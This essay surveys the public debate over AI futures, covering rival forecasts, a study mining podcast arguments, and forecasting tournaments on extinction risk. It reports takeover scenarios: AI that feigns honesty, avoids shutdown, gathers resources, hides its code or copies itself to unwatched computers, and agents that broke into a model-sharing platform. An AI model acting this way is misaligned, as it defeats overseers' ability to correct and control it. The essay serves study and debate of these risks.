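# Why public debate about AI futures gets stuck, and methods proposed to move it forward

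## The camps in the AI debate and where they differ

The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) is about how far and how fast AI will change the world, and whether people will be better off for it. Computer scientists, company executives, economists, politicians and campaigners take part. The wider public joined them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the months that followed, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, began to warn of AI's dangers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark heads, called on AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months.

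Two texts published in April 2025 gave the debate much of its current form. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, how AI could take over the work of improving itself and may escape human control. Two weeks later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they compare AI to electricity and expect its large effects to arrive gradually.

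### Speed and outcome are separate questions

An optimist about AI expects it to turn out well for humanity, and a pessimist expects it to turn out badly. Neither word implies a date. The website Doom or Bloom lines up public figures between those two expectations, and some of those it places close together agree that AI is bad news but agree on little else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to surpass people soon, is next to Ed Zitron, a writer best known for arguing that the AI industry is a bubble. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, long-standing critics of the claims companies make for AI, follow a few places later.

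Crossing the two questions gives four positions:

| | Expects a good outcome | Expects a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Rapid change** | Sam Altman | Daniel Kokotajlo |
| **Gradual change** | Arvind Narayanan | Branko Marcetic |

Some of them fit their squares only loosely. Altman, who runs OpenAI, has predicted human-level AI within a few years and promised a "glorious future", but also talks about the dangers. Narayanan's optimism depends on governments and companies doing a lot of hard work. Marcetic, a journalist at the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, thinks AI is nowhere near superintelligence and doesn't forecast when it might get there.

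Two more terms need defining, because people who use them loosely argue about different things. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do at a computer, including learning new tasks and working autonomously. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk by the teams behind the two 2025 texts, uses much the same definition. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

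### Why some expect rapid transformation

People who hold the rapid-transformation view expect AI to automate its own development and change the world drastically within about a decade. Their argument depends on automating a single occupation, AI research. Once AI can do the scientific and engineering work of building better AI, the better AI does that work faster, and the number of researchers a company can hire no longer limits the speed of progress.

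*AI 2027* quantifies this loop with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company with AI assistance makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only progress from better methods, which is roughly half of AI progress; the rest comes from more computing power. The story's fictional company, OpenBrain, reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and 50 in September.

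The forecasters dated each milestone by estimating how long human researchers alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that interval to reflect the speed-up from AI. If AI made research ten times faster throughout, ten years of work would take one. In the story, AI surpasses the best human programmer in March 2027 and, because of this speed-up, becomes far better than the best human at every cognitive task in December. The forecasters also allowed for a shortage of computing power for experiments. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, at about fifty times human speed, but the shortage limits the overall speed-up in progress to fifty-fold.

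The forecasters' main evidence at the time was a trend measured by the research group METR. The length of the coding tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. Extending the trend to 2027 is bold, and the forecasters acknowledged that their predictions past 2026 were much less grounded than the earlier ones. One of them, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative and has also done AI research. That combination is rare because superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, are usually generalists.

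A scenario is normally a coherent account of one possible future with stated assumptions, not a prediction. *AI 2027* is part scenario and part forecast. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called it their best guess and aimed for accuracy, but 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought progress from AI that matches a competent research engineer to superhuman AI could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story.

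### Why others expect a normal technology

On the normal-technology view, AI will change the world as electricity or the internet did, at the pace people adopt it and under human control. This view does not depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long causal chain between a new capability and its effect on society, and they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when a laboratory develops it.

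The chain has four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, gave language models as an example of the first step and AI code editors as an example of the second. Each step has a limit on how fast it can go, and better AI does little to raise some of these limits. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Self-driving cars needed two decades of improvement on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, while the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself in hours.

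It follows, as Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves, that neither a disappointing new model nor a brilliant one should change anyone's mind about the normal-technology view. This makes their position consistent, but it also means that test scores, the evidence people cite most often, cannot settle whether they are right.

Kokotajlo's group replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The adopters that matter most in the group's forecast are AI companies, the government and the armed forces. An AI company that uses its own model for research doesn't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. This is a good reply about the research loop, but it is weaker on what happens outside the laboratory, where the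 group has to assume that a superintelligence could persuade bureaucracies to drop their red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case on safety is separate from their case on jobs and growth, and a reader can accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees with them about jobs and growth but finds AI's dangers abnormal. They answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). They grant that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They argue that the risk from criminals depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Their precedent is software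 that searches for security flaws, which has outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone can download it, and it became a standard tool of defence.

### Great benefit or extinction

Altman and Kokotajlo disagree more about the consequences of AI progress than about its speed. Those who expect rapid and beneficial progress include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) describes them as believing that technological progress is inevitable and fundamentally benefits society.

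Their best argument is that if AI can cure diseases and make people richer, a year of caution means more deaths and lower incomes. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up incubator Y Combinator, adds that small companies cannot absorb the cost of safety rules, and others in this camp suspect that large companies want such rules for that reason. Huang calls the idea that AI could cause human extinction nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

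The argument from delay works only if he is right or nearly right. If there is no risk of extinction, waiting five years is pure loss. If the risk is one in ten, a five-year wait that made the technology much safer would be well worth it.

Those who expect extinction by default think the risk is far higher than that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. "By default" means unless somebody first learns how to make such a system safe, or stops people from building it. The claim does not depend on when the system is built, so it would apply equally to a superintelligence built in 2090.

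*AI 2027* describes one version of the mechanism. Developers can write down the goals they want an AI to have and train it towards them, but they cannot look inside the AI to check whether it has adopted them. Training rewards only what the graders can see, so a model that has learned to seem honest scores as well as one that is honest. Humans can catch many of the failures until the model becomes more capable than they are. A system with almost any goal of its own also has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. It need not hate anyone to do this; *AI 2027* compares its indifference to human preferences with most people's indifference to the preferences of insects.

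The fact that nobody can check an AI system's goals does not show that those goals will be bad, but it is a reason not to hand over control. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore keep AI systems under tight human control whether or not the systems have been aligned, meaning trained to act on people's values and intentions. They don't think this looks especially hard. Kokotajlo and his colleagues doubt that people can keep control of a system much cleverer than they are.

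### Harm from the AI that already exists

Present-harms critics object to the whole conversation about AI futures because they hold that talk of superintelligence draws attention from the damage AI does now. Their complaint became widely known through the response to the 2023 pause letter, which critics said focused on speculative risks and neglected what the industry was already doing to people. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas say that exchange made more people aware of a tension between two overlapping research communities, "AI ethics" and "AI safety".

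Marcetic's Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) is a recent statement of the case that AI is already doing harm. His leading example, taken from a CNN report, is an analyst at an American special operations command who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation. The danger came from people trusting a machine that makes mistakes, not from a very capable AI. On this account, exaggerated talk of AI's powers is also harmful because it encourages armies and hospitals to rely on tools that are not ready.

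Marcetic accepts that superintelligence is worth worrying about, so he disagrees with the pessimists mainly about priorities. His examples are good evidence that AI already does damage, but not that the extinction debate keeps people from dealing with it. Establishing that would take a different kind of study.

### Where the dispute stands, and why it counts as an impasse

The argument became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his warning had 142 million views on the social network X. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed in his job, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance at more than 10% in the next decade. Policymakers in Washington were already nervous because OpenAI's agents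 had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within two days, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was convening colleagues for a briefing on AI's dangers, and Ted Cruz, a Republican who wants America to win the AI race, was calling for guardrails.

Axios attributes part of the confusion to differences in what people see of the technology. An ordinary manager uses AI to search and tidy up emails, and wonders what the fuss is about, while an employee of an AI company works all day with models the public will not see for weeks.

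The press has struggled to describe the camps in the AI debate. eNCA identifies doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle made up of large companies hedging politically, but none of these groups represents gradual change. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, more accurately describes a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides.

The disagreement between the two 2025 texts persists even though their writers have listened to each other. Kokotajlo has debated both Narayanan and Kapoor, Lifland has debated Kapoor, and Narayanan and Kapoor counted eight to ten moderated conversations with opponents in about a year. Each side credits the other with good faith. While preparing their joint statement, they found that their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped, but their expectations for the long run remained very different.

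The two sides have found it harder to understand each other in writing. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, mostly talked past them in a long reply because he had mistaken their cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change what one or both sides believe about the larger dispute. Whether AI can improve itself is a crux for Alexander but mostly not for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the obstacles that matter lie outside the AI itself. They found live conversation much better for clearing up such misunderstandings, but clearing them up did not reconcile the two forecasts.

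New facts have not settled the disagreement. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and concludes that AI is spreading faster than any previous technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for help with a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before, and conclude that AI is spreading slowly. They observe that each side seems to grow more certain as evidence comes in. They also think a compromise would not help, because the two positions rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, and a mixture of the two may contradict itself.

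People trying to move the debate forward have looked for smaller things to agree on. One is an indicator, a measurement that would show which of several futures is arriving. Another is a conditional claim, such as "if A happens, then B follows", sometimes with a probability. People can accept or dispute such a claim whether or not they expect A to happen. For instance, both 2025 teams accept that if strong AGI comes into use within a decade, the world will not look normal.

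Governments have to act without knowing who is right. For that reason, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn a polarised argument into concrete strategies in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for the research organisation RAND. One view is that if AI is about to start improving itself, restrictions should come before it does. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that limits on who may release or use advanced models would gain a few months at most, because competitors catch up, and would give the state lasting power over research. They would focus instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as better computer security for hospitals and power grids or stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Supporters of both views want more transparency from AI companies and independent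 audits of their systems, but Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in 2026, had yet to see concrete federal action on either.

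## What recorded arguments show the two sides disagree about

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that Scott Alexander had mistaken their cruxes, but they are hardly neutral judges of that. Most of the AI debate is on record, so outsiders can check what each side's arguments depend on. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this with eight years of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with researchers, executives and writers. They found that guests with opposing views on existential risk disagreed mostly about causes and about the future. The guests disagreed about present facts and values much less often than the number of such claims in their arguments would suggest.

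### How the study takes arguments apart

Language models first summarized the guest's views on AI's risks and effects in each transcript, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. They then extracted 1,943 conclusions from the summaries, along with the premises that supported each one. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

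The models gave every premise one of five labels:

- A definition sets out what a word covers.
- A fact describes how things are or were.
- A forecast describes how things will be.
- A causal belief links one thing to another that it produces or prevents.
- A value rates something as good or bad.

"Fact" here means only that the guest presented the premise as a plain statement about the world. It may be false.

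People rarely spell out a whole argument. The investor Ray Dalio, for example, told Fridman that automation widens the gap between rich and poor, and that governments should treat this as an emergency. His conclusion follows only if the gap will not close by itself, which he never said. The models filled in missing premises like this one, on the assumption that guests meant their reasoning to be coherent. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one added premise. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts and 91% of their facts, but left 42.5% of their values and almost 40% of their definitions unstated. Listeners therefore have to guess at values and definitions far more often than at facts or forecasts.

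Next, the models sorted the conclusions by topic and marked each one as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. On existential risk, there were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and her co-authors paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, many of them from people who have never debated each other.

For each pair, the models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. Pairs that passed did not count as disagreements. For the rest, the models looked for the premises that clashed, then checked whether each clash would disappear if the speakers settled one of the others. A clash that would remain is a root disagreement.

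### A worked example: LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, concluded in his interview that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that engineers can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

LeCun expects progress to be gradual. He thinks engineers will build a system as clever as a cat before they build anything cleverer, and that they can add safeguards at each stage. He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement without first having a general theory of safety. He also expects many groups to be building AI at once, so people can use the other systems against one that goes rogue. If an AI tries to manipulate someone, he argues, that person's own AI assistant will block the attempt, as a spam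 filter blocks junk email.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the most complex software ever written would have to run for a century or more without a single bug, since an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. The models added his unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. Yampolskiy also argues that mathematical checks on software never reach certainty, and that a system able to rewrite itself could store parts of its code where its makers aren't looking.

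The models found seven clashes between these arguments and judged three of them to be roots:

- Will AI become more capable slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can well-behaved AI systems contain a rogue one, so that people can recover from a failure? (cause)
- People have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Does that record apply to a failure nobody could recover from? (fact)

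Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so none of these disagreements is about values. They do hold AI to different standards, since Yampolskiy wants a guarantee of safety and the turbojet comparison implies that AI only has to be safe enough. But that difference seems to follow from their disagreement about whether humanity could recover from a failure. Someone who thought we could survive one and learn from it would have less reason to demand certainty.

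The models also predicted that the other four clashes, including whether better AI is safer AI, would disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about how gradually AI will improve. This is doubtful, because a system that improves slowly could still hide its code. The models' summary of the forecast disagreement combines the pace of progress with whether control is possible at all, which is a causal question. Nothing in Yampolskiy's argument suggests that a decade of slow progress would reassure him, though a reader who took the "forecast" label at face value might expect it to.

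### Existential risk, jobs and relationships compared

Guests state many more facts than forecasts, so simply counting clashes would be misleading. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared what each pair of speakers disagreed about with what they talked about. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments together contain 23 premises, including 12 facts and three forecasts. If the two were equally likely to disagree about any premise, about half of their root disagreements would be about facts and an eighth about forecasts. Instead, a third are about facts and a third are about forecasts.

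The researchers did the same for all the contradictory pairs on existential risk, and for two other topics, jobs and human relationships. The table gives the average share of root disagreements of each kind, with the share expected by chance in brackets.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing pairs that contradict each other | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots about causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
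| Roots about forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Roots about facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Roots about values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Roots about definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk concern causes or forecasts. Almost a fifth concern facts, which is half the share expected by chance. More information about today's AI systems would therefore settle only a small part of this argument, unless it also bears on what later systems will do.

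The two sides contradict each other less directly in the debate about jobs. In almost two-thirds of the opposing pairs, one person could hold both views. Sam Altman and Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely, whether new work will appear without help from governments, and how much society owes to people who lose out when a change benefits the average person. Nearly half of the root disagreements in this debate are about forecasts, and time will settle much of that disagreement. For instance, the economist Paul Krugman saw no sign of robots taking everyone's job, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected modest losses for five years and rapid ones after that.

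On relationships, three-quarters of the opposing pairs were compatible. A chatbot can comfort one lonely person and draw another away from their friends. Where guests did contradict each other, values and definitions mattered more than in the other two debates. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, said 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman thinks contact with real people is preferable, and his argument didn't challenge results like hers. However, the topic had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the extra disagreement about values and definitions could be due to chance.

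The researchers also had the models group arguments that relied on the same mechanism. On existential risk, the most common pessimistic argument, made 14 times by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would displace humanity. The most common optimistic argument, made ten times, was that nobody can see a credible path to superintelligence any time soon. This claim is about timing and doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's case for extinction by default.

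Other optimists argued that AI will lack the urge to dominate because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution. Some argued that a truly intelligent system would be too wise to pursue a single destructive goal, and others argued that people can always switch it off. Any one of these reasons, if true, would justify optimism, so disproving one would convert only the people who relied on it.

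### What the method can miss

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. Language models had also written the summaries, and the students did not check the arguments against the original conversations. For the later steps, the main evidence of reliability is that the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, two models working separately found the same clash 74% of the time, and they gave it the same label in 85% of those cases. The LeCun example suggests that disagreements about forecasts and disagreements about causes are easy to confuse. If so, their combined share of two-thirds is more trustworthy than the division between them.

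All the data come from one podcast, whose host likes to talk about science and technology and chooses his guests. A study of parliamentary debates or trade union meetings might well find more disagreement about values. The topic matters too. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad, so people arguing about whether it is likely have little reason to disagree about values. Values would matter more in an argument about how much progress to give up for safety. The podcast guests reached 157 conclusions about regulation, but the researchers didn't pair those.

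Dividing the guests into two sides also hides the critics who focus on present harms. If a guest said that the real danger was bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that AGI-level catastrophe was speculative, the models could classify this as optimism about existential risk. The optimistic catalogue includes four such arguments. The people who made them were worried about AI but disagreed about which dangers the conversation should prioritize.

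The study covers what people said in public, which may differ from what convinced them in private. An executive who opposes regulation because it would cost his company money is unlikely to give that as his reason. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about motives, but they do address the concern that they missed values guests left unsaid. Their models added unstated values to the arguments so that these could also count as clashes. They also point to a separate project in which opposing forecasters argued for months and reached a similar diagnosis.

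### Rival readings of history

Some scholars think that a disagreement about forecasts is only the surface of a deeper one. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute about AI's future is more philosophical than technical. They set aside whether AI will be good or bad for people and compare those who expect it to transform society with those who doubt that it will. In their view the two camps give different answers to three questions, none of which science can settle:

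- Can a machine be intelligent, and how would anyone know?
- How much of history should people draw on when they predict the future of technology?
- Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or stall?

A long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis best illustrates the disagreement. Kurzweil believes that progress accelerates by a law that has held since the Big Bang, and he expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s. Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the same history fits an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The two curves look alike until the levelling off begins, so we cannot yet tell from the record which of them is right. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about when that will happen. Modis's method has also produced a wrong forecast. In 2005 he used an S-curve to estimate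 that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

Some of the three questions are easier to deal with than others. Whether a machine can be intelligent is largely a matter of definition, and people can avoid the question by discussing what AI does, since strong AGI would change the world whether or not philosophers called it intelligent.

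Measurement can partly answer the question about the pace of progress. Fisher and Severini describe it as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up progress elsewhere. Progress takes off if innovations win, with each one making the next easier, and stalls if bottlenecks win. They cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. But this evidence comes from an economy in which humans did the research, and people who hold the rapid-transformation view expect AI to change that.

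The two sides also disagree about which history to learn from, a harder question that keeps coming up in the podcast arguments. LeCun relies on the record of countermeasures to past technologies, and Yampolskiy denies that it applies to AI. Optimists about jobs point out that earlier machines created as much work as they destroyed, and some pessimists reply that no earlier machine could think.

None of the five labels covers disagreement about what counts as evidence, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. When Marc Andreessen said that arguments for extinction make no testable predictions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI might escape, the models labeled this a disagreement about a fact. In some other pairs, disputes about whether a probability estimate was good grounds for belief were labeled as disagreements about values. The shares for facts and values therefore include some disagreement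 about how to reason.

This makes the two accounts largely compatible. Koçak and colleagues identify where opposing arguments diverge, and Fisher and Severini suggest why people's forecasts differ. But they disagree about what to expect next. Koçak and colleagues think new evidence can change forecasts, while Fisher and Severini suspect that the underlying questions may never have full answers.

Both 2025 teams have grown more confident, which so far favours the gloomier view. But the rapid-transformation view includes rough dates. If AI research has not been automated by the late 2030s, supporters of that view will have to explain why, and Narayanan and Kapoor will have to do the same if it is automated next year.

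### Visions of the future, and the phrases people remember

Values are much more prominent in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, puts human survival first and wants governments to be able to halt AI development together. Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, puts growth first and trusts markets and entrepreneurs to provide it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, wants the communities that technology affects to share in decisions about it, including the decision not to build something.

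These are real differences about what a good society looks like and who should run it. But people write manifestos to declare their values, and three texts cannot show how often disagreements about AI stem from different values.

Andreessen and Yudkowsky are also one of the pairs in the podcast study, so the two readings can be compared. On the podcast, Andreessen said the argument that AI will cause extinction contradicts itself, because it depends on an AI clever enough to destroy the world but too stupid to question an instruction. Yudkowsky described a system that finds a security flaw, copies itself to a computer nobody is watching and improves itself there. They were disagreeing about whether extinction could happen, and valuing economic growth gives nobody a reason to welcome it. If both men put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred, however, their values would matter a great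 deal. Andreessen would probably accept that risk for faster growth, and Yudkowsky would not. Values seem to divide people more over what to do about a danger than over whether it exists.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three camps are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. "Deterministic" seems too strong. "If nobody intervenes, AI will entrench inequality" and "if nobody intervenes, AI will kill us" are both conditional claims, and people can examine them without accepting that either outcome is inevitable.

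Long arguments change as they spread. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied the frames, or ready-made interpretations, that people use to make sense of AI. They analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts, and conducted 57 interviews with people who work in the field. They found three recurring contests:

- Do experts build AI by writing rules, or do its abilities emerge from data and computing power?
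- Is it a tool or something more like a coworker?
- Should its development slow down or speed up?

The disagreement over method closely resembles one that Koçak and colleagues found on existential risk, between optimists who see AI as something people design and pessimists who see it as a process that can get beyond its makers' control. Someone who already thinks of AI as a tool will probably find LeCun's safeguards plausible before hearing any evidence for them. This would help explain why people who share the same facts differ so much in their causal beliefs. It is a guess, because Anthis and colleagues did not test whether the way people frame AI causes their beliefs about it. Their interviews date from 2021 and 2023 and their texts stop in mid-2024, so the data exclude more than two years of rapid change.

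They also describe how messages lose their details. A campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry. The listener remembers that superintelligence is coming, which sounds like an opportunity to an investor. Altman has said that Yudkowsky, who warns against building superintelligence, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Some people stop listening even earlier. One interviewee said that when he hears a word like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

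### What it would take to resolve each kind of disagreement

Koçak and colleagues match each kind of disagreement with a different remedy. The examples here come from the AI debate more widely.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Does AGI have to understand what it is doing? | Translating between the two uses of the word, or doing without it |
| Fact | How many doctors use AI to make a diagnosis? | Collecting data |
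| Forecast | Will AI replace most truck drivers within 15 years? | Updating as evidence arrives |
| Cause | Can well-behaved AI systems contain a rogue one? | Research, and tests for which the two sides predict different results |
| Value | How much risk is a faster cure for cancer worth? | Negotiation, or an appeal to values the other side already holds |

Definitions should come first, because people who use a word differently will collect different data. For example, the 2025 teams cite two surveys of doctors against each other. The surveys covered different uses of AI, so the gap between their results may have more to do with the questions than with how fast AI is spreading.

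Waiting to see whether forecasts come true and running experiments to test causes both work less well for disagreements about existential risk. Waiting is a reasonable way to find out what happens to truck drivers, but if the pessimists are right about extinction, the decisive evidence will arrive too late to use. No one can run the decisive experiment on a superintelligence, either. Researchers can test whether today's AI systems catch each other misbehaving, and LeCun and Yampolskiy might agree about the results, but they would still have to argue about whether those results apply to a far more capable system. Such tests can still narrow the disagreement, especially if each side says beforehand which results would surprise it.

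Disagreements about values call for negotiation, and opponents can often agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Altman and Dalio could support the same retraining scheme without settling what society owes to displaced workers. Koçak and colleagues see a greater danger that disagreements about causes and forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity, which could no longer be resolved with evidence.

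More data will not help resolve a disagreement about which historical examples are relevant as long as each side can dismiss the other's. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as evidence before either knew which view it would support.

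## What happened when people with opposing forecasts argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two experiments in which people who disagreed about AI tried to persuade each other. The first, in 2022, had 169 people argue for four months about threats to humanity. The second, in 2023, had 22 people argue for eight weeks about AI alone. Participants gave probabilities as well as arguments, so the institute could measure whether they changed their views, and very few did.

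### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The participants were volunteers, and the organizers' call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked anyone who wanted to join to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

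Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction in the tournament. According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* in Astral Codex Ten, the institute therefore awarded most of the money for things it could check: forecasts of nearer events, arguments that persuaded other participants, and correct guesses about what other participants would predict.

The questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the figures for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024).

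| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

AI experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Measured in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who thought the risk from AI was high also tended to think the risks from pandemics and nuclear war were high, so part of the gap may have little to do with AI.

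Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only some of the disagreement. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median forecast of extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' forecast without that assumption. The participants who were most and least worried about AI also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term indicators.

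### Why so few people changed their minds

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the result is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think when there is no risk that events will soon prove them wrong, rather than revising each probability in proportion to the evidence. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

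The second observation suggests a bias. The first is weaker evidence of one, because anyone who thinks AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes much more capable should make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

Some participants had more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organizers had asked people to persuade each other on too many questions, 59 in all. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant commented on the institute's announcement that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. A third wanted to set up calls, because complicated disagreements were hard to work through in comment threads.

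The experts were also an unusual sample, so we cannot infer from their forecasts what AI researchers in general believed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

It is also unclear how literally to take the smallest estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that people who answered in odds ("one in so many") estimated an extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but had no test results to support this.

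Alexander considered whether bad incentives or poor forecasters explained the disagreement, and concluded that it was real. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He joked that he was following the participants' example by refusing to move any further.

### Eleven against eleven

The 2023 experiment was an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views run together to find out why they disagree. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

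Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, including nine superforecasters. All 11 had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. "Sceptic" refers only to that forecast, and several of them found even a 1% risk alarming. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put the chance above 10%. The organizers began looking for them with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

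This time the organizers tried to improve the debate. The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organizations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two had to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

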